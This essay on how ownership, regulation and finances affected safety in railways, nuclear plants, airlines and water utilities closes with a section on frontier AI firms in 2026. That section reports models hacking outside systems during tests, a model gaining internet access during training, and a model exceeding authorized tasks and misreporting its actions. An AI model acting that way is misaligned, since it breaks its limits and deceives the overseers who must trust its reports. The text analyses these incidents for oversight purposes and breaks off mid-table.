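Employees had warned about some of the problems. In 1992 the engineer George Galatis objected that the company was moving all the fuel from Millstone's oldest reactor into a storage pool sooner after shutdown than the licence allowed. This made refuelling faster but put more heat into the pool. The company was slow to act, and other employees complained that it punished people who raised concerns. NRC staff had also known about the fuel transfers and had not stopped them.

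By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were shut down, and they needed the NRC's approval to restart. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never did.

MacAvoy and Rosenthal attribute the company's willingness to risk such an expensive shutdown to executive pay, which was tied to cutting costs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that skipping maintenance saves $20 million a year but adds a 5 percent yearly chance of a shutdown that costs $1 billion. Shareholders would lose an average of $50 million a year to save $20 million, so they should object. But a manager who receives 1 percent of the savings would earn an extra $200,000 a year, with a 60 percent chance of collecting it for ten years without a shutdown. In the decade before the actual shutdown, the company's earnings, share price and executive pay all improved.

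The board should have prevented this. Ira Millstein, a corporate lawyer who commented on the book for its publisher, describes directors who ignored explicit warnings and let managers reassure them. Northeast wanted to save money because it expected competition. But other utilities expected competition too and didn't have to close every reactor at their largest plant, so poor management and a weak board better explain why Northeast went so far. Galatis and other employees caught the problems first. The NRC acted late, but only it could make the company stop.

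### The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor found a large hole in the steel beside it. The lid was more than six inches thick, but at the bottom of the hole only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

The water, which contained boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the cracked nozzle and evaporated, leaving concentrated acid that dissolved the steel. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems. The NRC later estimated that the plant's problems had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the preceding year, 60 times the agency's benchmark.

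The leak had probably begun in the mid-1990s, and there were signs of it. Workers saw rust-coloured deposits on the lid during the 2000 refuelling, and filters inside the building kept clogging with rust. Engineers had proposed larger openings above the lid to make it easier to inspect and clean, but managers had repeatedly postponed the work since 1990. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, concluded in its own investigation that managers had focused on production and done the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator.

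In August 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut its plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had done this largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, although the NRC's chairman disputed that. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections. In 2006 it admitted that employees had made false statements, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

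Routine measures had given little warning. Before the discovery, the NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and the reactor had run reliably. A slow leak can do severe damage without causing an emergency shutdown, and shutting down the reactor to look for it would have reduced the plant's output.

Davis-Besse had not been sold. FirstEnergy's investor-owned utilities owned it throughout, under traditional price regulation until Ohio opened its retail electricity market in January 2001. The state then froze customers' rates for several years, so FirstEnergy could not raise them to cover an outage. The freeze gave the company a stronger reason to avoid breakdowns, but also a reason to delay the inspection.

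Competition can therefore explain at most the last year of a much longer problem. Poor management explains it better, and the NRC made the problem worse by accepting the delay. The workers found the hole during an inspection that the NRC had demanded, but neither the company nor the NRC had expected one.

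## Are publicly owned operators safer?

Publicly owned operators do not seem safer in general. In the United States, government-owned power plants and water utilities break environmental rules slightly more often than private ones, although small private water companies more often skip the tests that would reveal a problem. State-owned railways and nuclear sites have had failures much like those at Hatfield and British Energy. Britain is now taking its train companies back into public ownership, but nobody can measure the effect on safety yet.

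### Do public operators obey the rules?

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private operators that provide the same service under the same federal law. They examined air pollution violations at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. They also examined drinking water violations from 2010 to 2013 at 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned about a tenth of the power plants, a fifth of the hospitals and nine-tenths of the water utilities. The study controlled for local incomes, past violations and differences between states, among other things.

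Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 percent more likely than private ones to be breaking air pollution law in a given year, and about 20 percent more likely to be on the list of serious violators. Only about 5 percent of plants and hospitals were on that list in a typical year, so the 20 percent difference means roughly one extra serious violator for every 100 public facilities. Compared with private ones, public water utilities had 14 percent more health-related violations, such as too much of a contaminant in the water, and 29 percent more monitoring violations, which include missed tests and late reports.

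The evidence on punishment is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the law were about 20 percent less likely than private ones to receive a financial penalty. But they were almost as likely to face some kind of punitive measure, and the difference in formal action against water utilities could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro still count the water result as support, partly because their data cover nearly every utility of that size. But even with complete data, chance affects which utilities face formal action, so only the result on financial penalties is reliable.

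They argue that public managers find it harder to comply with regulations because they need politicians to approve higher prices or new spending, while a private utility can usually recover the cost through its regulated rates. They also argue that public bodies risk less by breaking the rules. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and a regulator can hardly close a city's only water supply. Public bodies can also ask politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generates electricity, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

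The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal drew a broader conclusion in 1977: "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." Konisky and Teodoro's results are too modest to support that. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. They also compared different facilities instead of following the same ones through a change of owner, and public utilities may serve places that private companies do not want. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

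Part of the proposed explanation is rate regulation rather than ownership. If private utilities comply more because regulated rates cover the cost of compliance, a private company without that guarantee might not comply more than a public one.

### Why studies of drinking water disagree

Other researchers compared the same kinds of water violations and found a different pattern. *Public or Private Drinking Water?* (Kosec and Wallsten, 2005) covered every American community water system, meaning one that supplies the same people all year. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow) used three decades of records, and *Approximating Community Water System Service Areas* (Marcillo, Krometis and Krometis, 2021) studied Virginia.

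| Study | Systems | Health-related violations | Monitoring violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konisky and Teodoro | Serving at least 10,000 people, 2010–13 | More at public systems | More at public systems |
| Kosec and Wallsten | All community systems, 1997–2003 | Slightly more at public systems | Slightly more at private systems |
| Fu and colleagues | Systems of all sizes, 1988–2017 | More at public systems | More at private systems |
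| Marcillo and colleagues | 662 systems in Virginia, 2006–16 | No significant difference | More at private systems |

System size explains much of the disagreement about monitoring. Most private systems are tiny, and Konisky and Teodoro excluded tiny systems. Kosec and Wallsten found that their results reversed for systems serving more than 100,000 people. The estimates by Fu and colleagues also imply that public community systems serving more than 50,000 people had more monitoring violations than private ones of that size, but that comparison includes very few private systems, so it is not very reliable.

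Fu and colleagues suspect that some private operators skip tests they expect to fail, because a missed test usually brings a mild response from the regulator, whereas a failed one can lead to expensive repairs. They noticed that many private systems never submitted the missing samples. If private operators are skipping tests deliberately, the count of health-related violations makes them look safer than they are. Fu and colleagues do not conclude that public water is less safe.

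Some systems may also have missed tests because they were short of money. Marcillo and colleagues report that 52 percent of very small private systems in the United States operated at a loss in 2006, up from 39 percent in 2000. A mobile home park that runs its own well may lack the staff to take samples on time.

The differences between public and private water systems are small. Fu and colleagues estimate that a public community system has about one more health-related violation per century than a similar private one, and about one fewer monitoring violation per decade. Errors in the data could matter for differences this small. *Private Water Utilities*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the federal records needed clearer definitions of ownership and some corrections.

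Sorensen Montoya (2024), in *Privatization and Quality*, avoided some of these problems by following systems through a sale. She compared 49 municipal systems that private companies bought in Illinois, Indiana, Missouri and Pennsylvania with similar systems that stayed public. The sold systems had about 1.4 fewer violations a year than expected without the sale. An index of regulated contaminants also fell by 20 percent, which makes it less likely that the new owners merely reported fewer problems. They could still have skipped some samples, however.

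This is the best evidence here that private ownership can improve water quality in a rich country, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. Systems in her sample averaged only 1.17 violations a year, so the sold systems would have needed an unusually bad record for the sale to prevent 1.4. Towns may sell water systems that are in trouble, and some of those systems would have improved anyway. The buyers were also often large companies with more specialists than a small town can employ, and a bigger public utility might have offered the same expertise.

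Public owners can also cut costs in ways that make a service less safe. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the local river to save money, while a state-appointed manager controlled its finances. The city did not add the treatment that would have kept the water from corroding old pipes, and lead got into the supply. State regulators were slow to admit the problem, and the federal regulator was slow to overrule them.

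### Clapham Junction

On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in south London, and an empty train then hit the wreckage. The signal behind the train in front should have turned red. A technician had rewired it two weeks earlier and left an old wire loose, with its bare end close to the terminal it had been connected to. Further work the day before the crash disturbed the wire, which touched the terminal and stopped the signal from turning red.

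Anthony Hidden's public inquiry found that the technician had worked this way for years without anyone correcting him. He had taken one day off in the previous thirteen weeks. His supervisor did not inspect the work, and nobody did the independent wire count that would have revealed the mistake. British Rail's managers sincerely wanted a safe railway, but they had not checked whether staff followed the procedures.

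British Rail employed its own signalling engineers and had no shareholders, so neither profit nor the contracts of the 1990s can explain the crash. In 1991 a court fined it £250,000. The judge said a much larger fine would have to come from fares or from money for improving the railway. Konisky and Teodoro describe this difficulty with fining public operators, although a private monopoly can also pass fines on to its customers.

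The inquiry led to stricter testing and limits on working hours. In August 2017, when the track was again publicly owned, a wiring error during signalling work caused a train leaving London Waterloo to hit a row of engineering wagons. Nobody was hurt, but the Rail Accident Investigation Branch warned that the industry was beginning to forget what it had learned from Clapham Junction.

### Dounreay and Sellafield

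The audit of British Energy followed a similar one at a state-owned site. In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear research site in the north of Scotland, and part of the site lost its normal electricity supply for about 16 hours. Safety and environmental inspectors then audited the whole site and made 143 recommendations. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Dounreay for the government, depended so heavily on contractors that it no longer had enough expertise to supervise them.

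The government had split up the authority in the mid-1990s and privatized its commercial arm, AEA Technology, in 1996. The inspectors thought this reorganization had weakened the authority's management and technical base. Dounreay therefore shows that contracting out and fragmentation can weaken an operator even when the state still owns it.

The British government wholly owned British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran the Sellafield site in north-west England. In 1999 workers there were found to have falsified measurements of fuel pellets for a Japanese customer by copying figures from earlier batches. Automatic equipment had also measured the pellets, and nuclear inspectors concluded that the fuel was safe. But their wider inspection of the site found too few resources for safety management and weak independent checking. In February 2000 they gave BNFL two months to produce a plan to fix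 these problems.

BNFL was selling fuel commercially, and ministers hoped to sell up to 49 percent of the company to private investors. A supporter of public ownership could reasonably blame these pressures. But few state-owned operators are free of them, so it is more useful to compare private operators with public operators as they are.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors

TVA had no shareholders, and its own board set its prices without an outside regulator. By August 1985 it had shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety problems. The three at Browns Ferry in Alabama had stopped by March. TVA then shut down the two at Sequoyah in Tennessee because it could not show that important equipment would keep working in the heat and steam of an accident.

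An earlier warning came in 1975, when a worker at Browns Ferry used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged about 1,600 cables, including some that controlled emergency cooling. In the 1980s employees also raised thousands of concerns about Watts Bar, a TVA plant still under construction, and many said they feared punishment for speaking up. Millstone's private owner faced similar complaints a decade later.

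The NRC made TVA correct the problems before restarting its reactors. TVA brought in a retired admiral to run its nuclear programme, and the first Sequoyah reactor restarted in 1988. One Browns Ferry reactor stayed shut until 2007.

This is an exception to the claim that governments cannot discipline other governments. A fine might have had little effect on TVA, and Congress had already protected it from one environmental law. But the NRC could refuse permission to run the reactors, and TVA went without their electricity for years. That power worked on both a federal corporation and the private owner of Millstone, although serious problems had built up at each first.

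### Network Rail's record

Network Rail, which took over Railtrack's network, allows a comparison in the other direction. In October 2003 it decided to end its maintenance contracts and employ the workers itself. About 15,000 people had moved to Network Rail by the following summer. This reversed part of the fragmentation of the 1990s, although Network Rail still hired contractors for much of its construction and renewal work.

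Broken rails, the precursor that had worried regulators before Hatfield, became far less common. Britain averaged about 740 a year under British Rail and Railtrack, and had more than 900 in 1999/2000. It had fewer than 200 in 2006/07 and in almost every year since. This is strong evidence that the rails themselves became safer. But the number was already falling before Network Rail took over, and Network Rail had much more money and better inspection trains than Railtrack, which might have achieved some of this improvement with the same budget.

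Network Rail's move to bring maintenance in-house did not prevent the derailment at Grayrigg in Cumbria on 23 February 2007, which killed one passenger. An express train ran over faulty points, the movable rails that guide trains from one track to another. The bars that held those rails apart had come loose or broken, and an inspection missed five days earlier would probably have revealed the damage. In 2002, points badly maintained by a private contractor had also caused a crash at Potters Bar that killed seven people. The Grayrigg investigators found that Network Rail did not fully understand how its points could fail, and changing the workers' employer could not fix that.

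The government already guaranteed Network Rail's debts when the Office for National Statistics reclassified the company as part of central government in September 2014. The change added about £34 billion to the public debt. The company kept the same tracks and safety regulator, but it now had to borrow from the government, within a fixed limit.

If the argument about soft budgets is right, a limit like this could lead a public operator to neglect its track. Network Rail did postpone some renewals in the following years as its costs rose. Broken rails did not increase much, but rails can take decades to wear out, so a few good years do not rule out later harm.

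On 12 August 2020, after very heavy rain, a passenger train hit stones that had washed onto the track at Carmont in north-east Scotland. The driver, the conductor and a passenger died. The stones came from a drain that the contractor Carillion had not built as designed. Network Rail had not noticed the difference, and there was no sign that anyone had inspected the upper part of the drain after it was completed. Controllers knew about the flooding in the area but did not slow the train, which was travelling at 73 mph, close to the normal limit.

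As at Hatfield, the track owner had not checked its contractor's work properly and let a train run at normal speed despite reason for caution. No shareholders were involved, so this kind of failure can happen without private ownership, although one accident is little evidence of how often it happens.

In 2023 a court fined Network Rail £6.7 million over the Carmont derailment, which Network Rail in effect paid with public money. Orders to change working methods have probably had more effect. After a train killed two track workers at Margam in Wales in 2019, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) formally required Network Rail to protect its workers better. Within a few years Network Rail had almost stopped relying on lookouts to warn workers of approaching trains.

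### The return of the train companies

The UK government took over four English train operators between 2018 and 2023 after financial trouble or poor service, and by 2024 the Scottish and Welsh governments also ran their own. The Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024 then made public operation the default when a private contract ends. South Western Railway was the first to transfer under the act, in May 2025. By 13 October 2026, ten of the 14 English operators under contract to the government were publicly owned, according to the Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (2026).

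These transfers change less than "renationalization" suggests. Network Rail already owned the track, and leasing companies still own most of the trains. The private operators had also lost most of their commercial freedom during the pandemic, when the government took over their revenue and costs and began paying them a fee. Drivers and maintenance staff mostly keep their jobs, and ORR still enforces safety law.

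Creating Great British Railways (GBR) will be a larger change, bringing the track and most passenger trains under one public body and ending much of the fragmentation that began in 1994. In November 2026 the bill to create it was still before Parliament, and the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill veterans and service personnel amendment* (2026) announced another government amendment. GBR's headquarters in Derby should be ready by spring 2029, according to *Great British Railways takes shape as HQ and apprenticeship scheme confirmed* (2026).

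Economic regulation will change as well. According to *The Railways Bill* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, ORR would monitor GBR's compliance with its licence but could not fine GBR for breaking it. ORR would refer some other concerns to the transport secretary, who could then give GBR instructions. ORR's safety powers would stay the same. This fits Konisky and Teodoro's view that fining a public body makes little sense, but it also means ministers will both own the railway and decide what happens when it performs badly on matters outside its licence.

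It is too early to say whether public ownership has affected safety. Fatal train accidents are now so rare that even ten years of data would probably not reveal a doubling of the risk.

Red signals that drivers pass by mistake would be a better measure, because there are around 300 a year. Suppose half involve companies that have transferred and half companies that have not. After one year, a 30 percent rise at the transferred companies would mean about 45 extra incidents, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of 25 in either direction. Three years of data would make a 30 percent rise obvious but would still not reliably reveal a 10 percent rise.

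The transfers since 2025 are fairly good for this kind of study because their timing has depended mainly on when contracts ended. The earlier takeovers are less useful because the government mostly took over companies that were already in trouble. But the government plans to transfer the remaining operators by the end of 2027, which will leave few similar private companies for comparison. The creation of GBR will later change the structure of the whole railway at once. Researchers will have only the few years between the transfers and that change to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of reuniting track and train.

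## What kept safety up where ownership changed?

Public and private operators have failed in much the same ways, so ownership alone cannot explain why some reforms went well and others badly. The reforms that went well tended to share five conditions: failures cost the owner revenue, a regulator could inspect the operation and stop it, the owner was financially sound, reorganization was slow enough for the company to keep its knowledge, and each firm knew its responsibilities where its work connected with another firm's. The evidence is strongest for the effect of lost revenue on everyday reliability, and weakest for a clear division of responsibility between firms.

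The 2001 report for the NRC on airlines, railroads and nuclear power found trouble mainly around mergers, contractors, staff cuts and weak finances. The NRC had asked the researchers to look for problems that might recur at American reactors, so the report is better evidence of where trouble arises than of how often it does.

### Failures that cost the owner money

Kennet, whose study the NRC report describes, traced the histories of 42 aircraft engines between 1964 and 1988 and found that they did not shut down in flight more often after Congress deregulated American air travel in 1978. One common type shut down less often than before. People had feared that airlines would neglect maintenance, and airlines did run their engines for longer between major overhauls after deregulation.

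Airlines had probably been overhauling engines more often than they needed to. Every overhaul gives mechanics a chance to make a mistake, so fewer overhauls can make an engine more reliable. Because an engine failure costs an airline money immediately, airlines had a good reason to find out how long they could safely wait between overhauls.

American railroads spent about 4.5 times as much on track in 1985 as in 1975. A derailment blocks the line and damages freight that the railroad must pay for, so better track protected their income. The railroads also cut their workforce from 483,000 in 1976 to 182,000 in 1996, which may have made them less safe. Federal investigators later found that fatigue and understaffing had contributed to major accidents, and safety improved more slowly after 1987.

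There is strong evidence that owners look after equipment when its failure interrupts their income. Evidence from engines, track and the American reactors that utilities sold all supports this, and the reactor studies had a comparison group. The evidence does not cover faults that leave the service running. At Hatfield, the penalties for delay even gave Railtrack a reason to keep trains at full speed over a bad rail.

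### Regulators with enough reach

Federal inspection may have made American railroads safer before higher spending on track did. By Savage's figures, the rate of collisions and derailments caused by bad track peaked in 1978 and then fell as federal inspectors began to check much more of the track. Railroads did not sharply increase their spending on track until 1982. From then until the mid-1990s, spending and inspection moved together, so their effects are hard to separate.

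Britain's Railway Inspectorate doubled its staff to about 70 before privatization and had about 200 by 2006. But it had only 98 in March 1999, a few months before the Ladbroke Grove crash, and the OECD report suggests the government may have been too slow to add more. A divided railway needs more inspectors because it has more companies, newcomers and documents to check.

The United States cut its aviation inspectors as their work increased. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost 18 percent of its field inspector positions between 1981 and 1984, while many new airlines were starting up. It had 4.5 inspectors per airline in 1976 and 1.5 in 1985. By the mid-1980s, inspectors spent more than three-quarters of their time certifying new airlines, which left little time to check established ones.

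Yet flying did not become more dangerous overall. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, found that airlines had about 30 percent fewer accidents in 1978–86 than the long-term trend implied, although the difference was not statistically significant for accidents per departure. Better aircraft and training may have made up for weaker inspection. But the rate of accidents from pilot error was twice as high in 1986–88 as in 1979–85, though still lower than before deregulation.

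The FAA also targeted its inspections poorly. ValuJet, a fast-growing new airline, had an incident rate 40 percent above average, but through 1994 the FAA inspected it only about a third as often as large new airlines in general. In May 1996 one of its planes crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board, and the airline stopped flying the next month under pressure from the FAA.

The number of inspectors therefore seems to matter less than where they look and whether they can stop the work. Millstone's owner and the Tennessee Valley Authority both corrected long-standing problems once the NRC refused to let their reactors run. Such cases are fairly consistent, but the evidence for this condition is only moderate because governments kept a safety regulator through all these reforms, which leaves no case without one for comparison.

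### Solvent owners

Rose's 1987 study followed 31 airlines from 1955 to 1983 and found only weak evidence that less profitable airlines had more accidents. Her later work, with data to 1986, found a clearer link. According to the NRC report's summary, an airline whose operating margin rose from 5 to 10 percent of revenue could expect about 5 percent fewer accidents and more than 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest at small airlines.

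The same report describes Golbe's study of American railroads in the 1960s, which found a similar pattern only among railroads that were losing money, where those with smaller losses had fewer accidents. Higher profits generally made no difference among profitable railroads. This suggests that an owner needs enough money to avoid financial distress, and that profits beyond that do little for safety. But the study had only nine to sixteen unprofitable railroads in any year.

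Limited liability could explain the pattern, because shareholders in a nearly bankrupt company have little left to lose if it skips maintenance and a crash follows. Rose points out that other pressures discourage skipping maintenance. Insurers can raise premiums, passengers can choose another airline, and crews have their own lives at stake. An owner hoping to sell the airline to a rival will also get less for it after a crash.

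There is moderate evidence that weak finances are a warning sign of accidents, and weaker evidence that they cause them. Eastern Airlines seems to fit the causal theory, since it was financially weak when the government fined it $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986, and prosecutors later charged supervisors with falsifying records. But Oster and colleagues, whom the NRC report also cites, found little connection between changes in airlines' profits and their spending on maintenance. Bad managers could also cause both losses and accidents.

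### Keeping knowledge through a reorganization

When Republic Airlines merged with Airwest, all of Airwest's DC-9 pilots had to switch to Republic's procedures on a single day. In 1983 a Republic flight lost power at 35,000 feet and fell to 13,000 feet before the crew restarted the engines. One aviation writer suspects that confusion over the fuel pump procedure contributed. After USAir absorbed two other airlines, its pilots deviated from the rules at roughly twice the previous rate, which fell only gradually over the next five years.

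Union Pacific's takeover of the Southern Pacific railroad in 1996 went worse, and three accidents soon killed seven employees. Federal investigators blamed understaffing, fatigue, thin supervision and poor dispatching, and the head of the railroad regulator said there had been no apparent warning. The government then proposed that merging railroads first submit a safety plan for approval. Britain's nuclear inspectors soon introduced a similar requirement for staff cuts.

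Rapid growth can cause similar problems. Between 1990 and 1994, new American airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 at established ones. The difference appeared only after the new airlines' first year. Congress's auditors suggested that they had added planes faster than they had learned to manage them.

Still, most of these mergers took place while safety was improving, and the companies that assembled fleets of reactors seem to have run them well. The NRC report cites no study that compares fast reorganizations with slow ones. The evidence for going slowly is therefore fairly weak and consists mostly of particular failures, including the loss of engineers at British Energy.

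### Gaps between firms

American railroads constantly exchange freight cars. Under their contracts, a railroad that receives an unsafe car can take it out of service, repair it and bill the owner. Small railroads therefore have a reason to maintain their cars to the standards of the large railroads they connect with.

The ValuJet crash shows what can happen without such a check. Workers at a maintenance contractor packed old oxygen generators without the required safety caps, ValuJet carried them as cargo, and they started a fire. The airline had not supervised the contractor properly, and the FAA had not made sure that the airline did so.

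Britain separated its track from its trains while Japan mostly kept them together, and accidents fell at similar rates in both countries, so dividing a railway doesn't seem to have had a large effect on everyday accidents. The evidence that clear responsibility helped keep safety up is weak because it comes mainly from investigations of individual crashes.

### Why private incentives fall short for disasters

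The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island released little radiation, but it nearly ruined the plant's owner. The clean-up alone was expected to cost about $1 billion, and the undamaged reactor next door did not restart until 1985. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) observes that a nuclear accident can cost the utility more than it costs the public.

That gives an owner a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, but much less reason to limit the harm from one. Once the fuel has melted, the owner has lost the reactor whether or not radiation escapes, so a strong containment building and a good evacuation plan mainly protect the neighbours. A bad enough accident can also cost far more than the owner has. After the Fukushima meltdowns, the Japanese government had to take control of the plant's owner to keep it solvent.

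American law limits the owner's loss further. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to compensate victims of nuclear accidents and to encourage companies to build reactors. Under the rules in force in 1987, private insurance paid for the first $160 million of damage to the public. The owners of all the country's roughly 100 reactors then had to contribute up to $5 million per reactor, or $500 million altogether. Neither the plant's owner nor its suppliers owed anything above that total of $660 million. Congress has since greatly raised the limit but has not removed it.

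Careless owners paid the same insurance contribution as careful ones. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how long a utility would wait to install safety equipment that the NRC had required without setting a deadline. In the model, a utility facing a contribution of $5 million per reactor waited 3.8 years. Raising the contribution to $65 million shortened the wait only to about 3.6 years, but adding a 30 percent discount for plants with the equipment cut it to less than 1.7 years. The exact figures depend on assumed costs and accident risks, but it makes sense that insurance encourages care only if careful owners pay less.

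### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, so they have a financial interest in how well other companies run their plants. They also share the political consequences. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for a time and ordered changes at reactors across the country, including well-run ones.

Later in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. INPO grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades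 when it sets premiums, so running a plant carefully can lower its owner's premium.

INPO cannot shut down a reactor, and its repeated warnings to Philadelphia Electric about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant had little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Pressure from other companies seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

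It is hard to tell how much INPO has improved safety, because the NRC became stricter at the same time. INPO's inspections failed to prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Nuclear operators may also find it unusually easy to cooperate, because their plants compete mainly with coal and gas and not with each other, according to an industry leader quoted in the NRC report. Even so, American utilities cut their contributions to a joint research institute by almost a third between 1994 and 1996 as competition approached, though nuclear research probably suffered less.

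### The conditions in each case

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially when technology was improving in all of the cases. American airlines and British railways became safer overall without meeting every condition. But the failures that did occur often match the conditions that were missing.

| Case | Failure costs the owner revenue | Regulator can inspect and stop work | Sound finances | Knowledge kept | Clear responsibility | Outcome |
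|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads after 1980 | Yes | Yes, with more inspection | Much improved | Mostly, but some mergers went badly | Yes, through contracts | Fewer accidents |
| US airlines after 1978 | Yes | Too few inspectors at first | Weak at some airlines | Strained by mergers and growth | Weak with some contractors | Accidents kept falling |
| British railways, 1994–2000 | Partly; speed limits also cost money | Yes, but relied heavily on Railtrack | Sound until Hatfield | No | No | Fewer accidents overall, but Hatfield |
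| Japanese railways after 1987 | Yes | Yes | Sound at the largest companies | Probably | Yes | No detectable overall harm, but Amagasaki |
| British Energy, 1996–2002 | Yes | Yes | Good, then near collapse | No, until inspectors halted cuts | Strained by use of contractors | No serious accident, but lost expertise |
| US reactors after sale | Yes, strongly | Yes | Good until gas prices fell | Mostly | Yes | More reliable; disaster risk unknown |
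| English water after 1989 | Weakly for sewage | Strong for tap water, weaker for sewage | Poor at Thames Water | Probably | Mostly | Safer tap water, continuing pollution |
| **Strength of evidence** | Strong for everyday faults | Moderate | Moderate as a warning sign | Fairly weak | Weak, mostly single crashes | |

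## Does frontier AI meet the conditions that kept privatized industries safe?

Frontier AI companies met only some of these conditions at the end of 2026. The best-documented company had plenty of money, and delaying a new model was expensive enough to matter. But products often kept running normally after a dangerous failure, no regulator had the power over AI that the NRC has over reactors, and development had at times moved faster than the companies' own safety checks. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and much of it is their own account of what went wrong.

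No government ever owned either company, so American railroads and merchant reactors are closer comparisons than British Rail.

### Did the incidents of 2026 cost the companies money?

In July 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

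More delays followed. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, and those rules required it to slow the model's development (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Before training resumed, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had gone beyond its authorized tasks and sometimes misreported its actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

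Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps. The company stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These pauses delayed research, but the companies could keep selling the models they had already released. In October Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, when it disclosed the incidents, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Revenue had grown much faster in the second quarter, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to strong competition and customers' dislike of some Claude models. If the incidents drove customers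 away, the effect was too small to see in these totals.

However, a company that stopped developing models for half a year could lose much of its business to rivals. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This gives a company a reason to avoid any incident that would force it to stop. It also gives it a reason to carry on after an incident if nobody forces it to stop. Railtrack's penalties for delay had a similar effect before Hatfield.

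Companies have the strongest commercial reason to fix the faults that customers notice. Businesses don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so GPT-6.1 Astra's faults might have hurt sales even if they never caused an accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a less visible failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. A missing filter doesn't interrupt a chat, just as a broken emergency pump doesn't by itself stop a reactor from producing power, so no loss of service would have alerted the company.

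In the spring, without waiting for an incident, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. This is good evidence that a private AI company will sometimes give up revenue to reduce a risk. But part of the risk was that attackers might steal its models, which would hurt Anthropic itself.

In February 2026, two months before that effort began, Anthropic withdrew its most expensive safety promise, which was to stop development if a model became too capable for the company to control. It replaced the promise with public goals and a more flexible process. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a general slowdown unless the whole industry takes part.

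The summer's pauses show that Anthropic can stop some of its work for a few weeks without the old promise. But the promise mattered most when stopping would let a rival take the lead, and no pause in 2026 tested whether Anthropic would stop in that situation. Selling shares to the public may make such a pause harder. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* points out that analysts could judge Anthropic too slow if OpenAI released a more powerful product first, even if Anthropic had been right to wait.

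### Who can stop the work?

The NRC stations inspectors at every operating reactor and can keep a plant shut until its owner fixes the problems, as it did at Millstone. Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI, but with weaker powers:

| Rule | Main requirement | Strongest consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor licensing | A licence before the reactor can run | The NRC can shut the plant |
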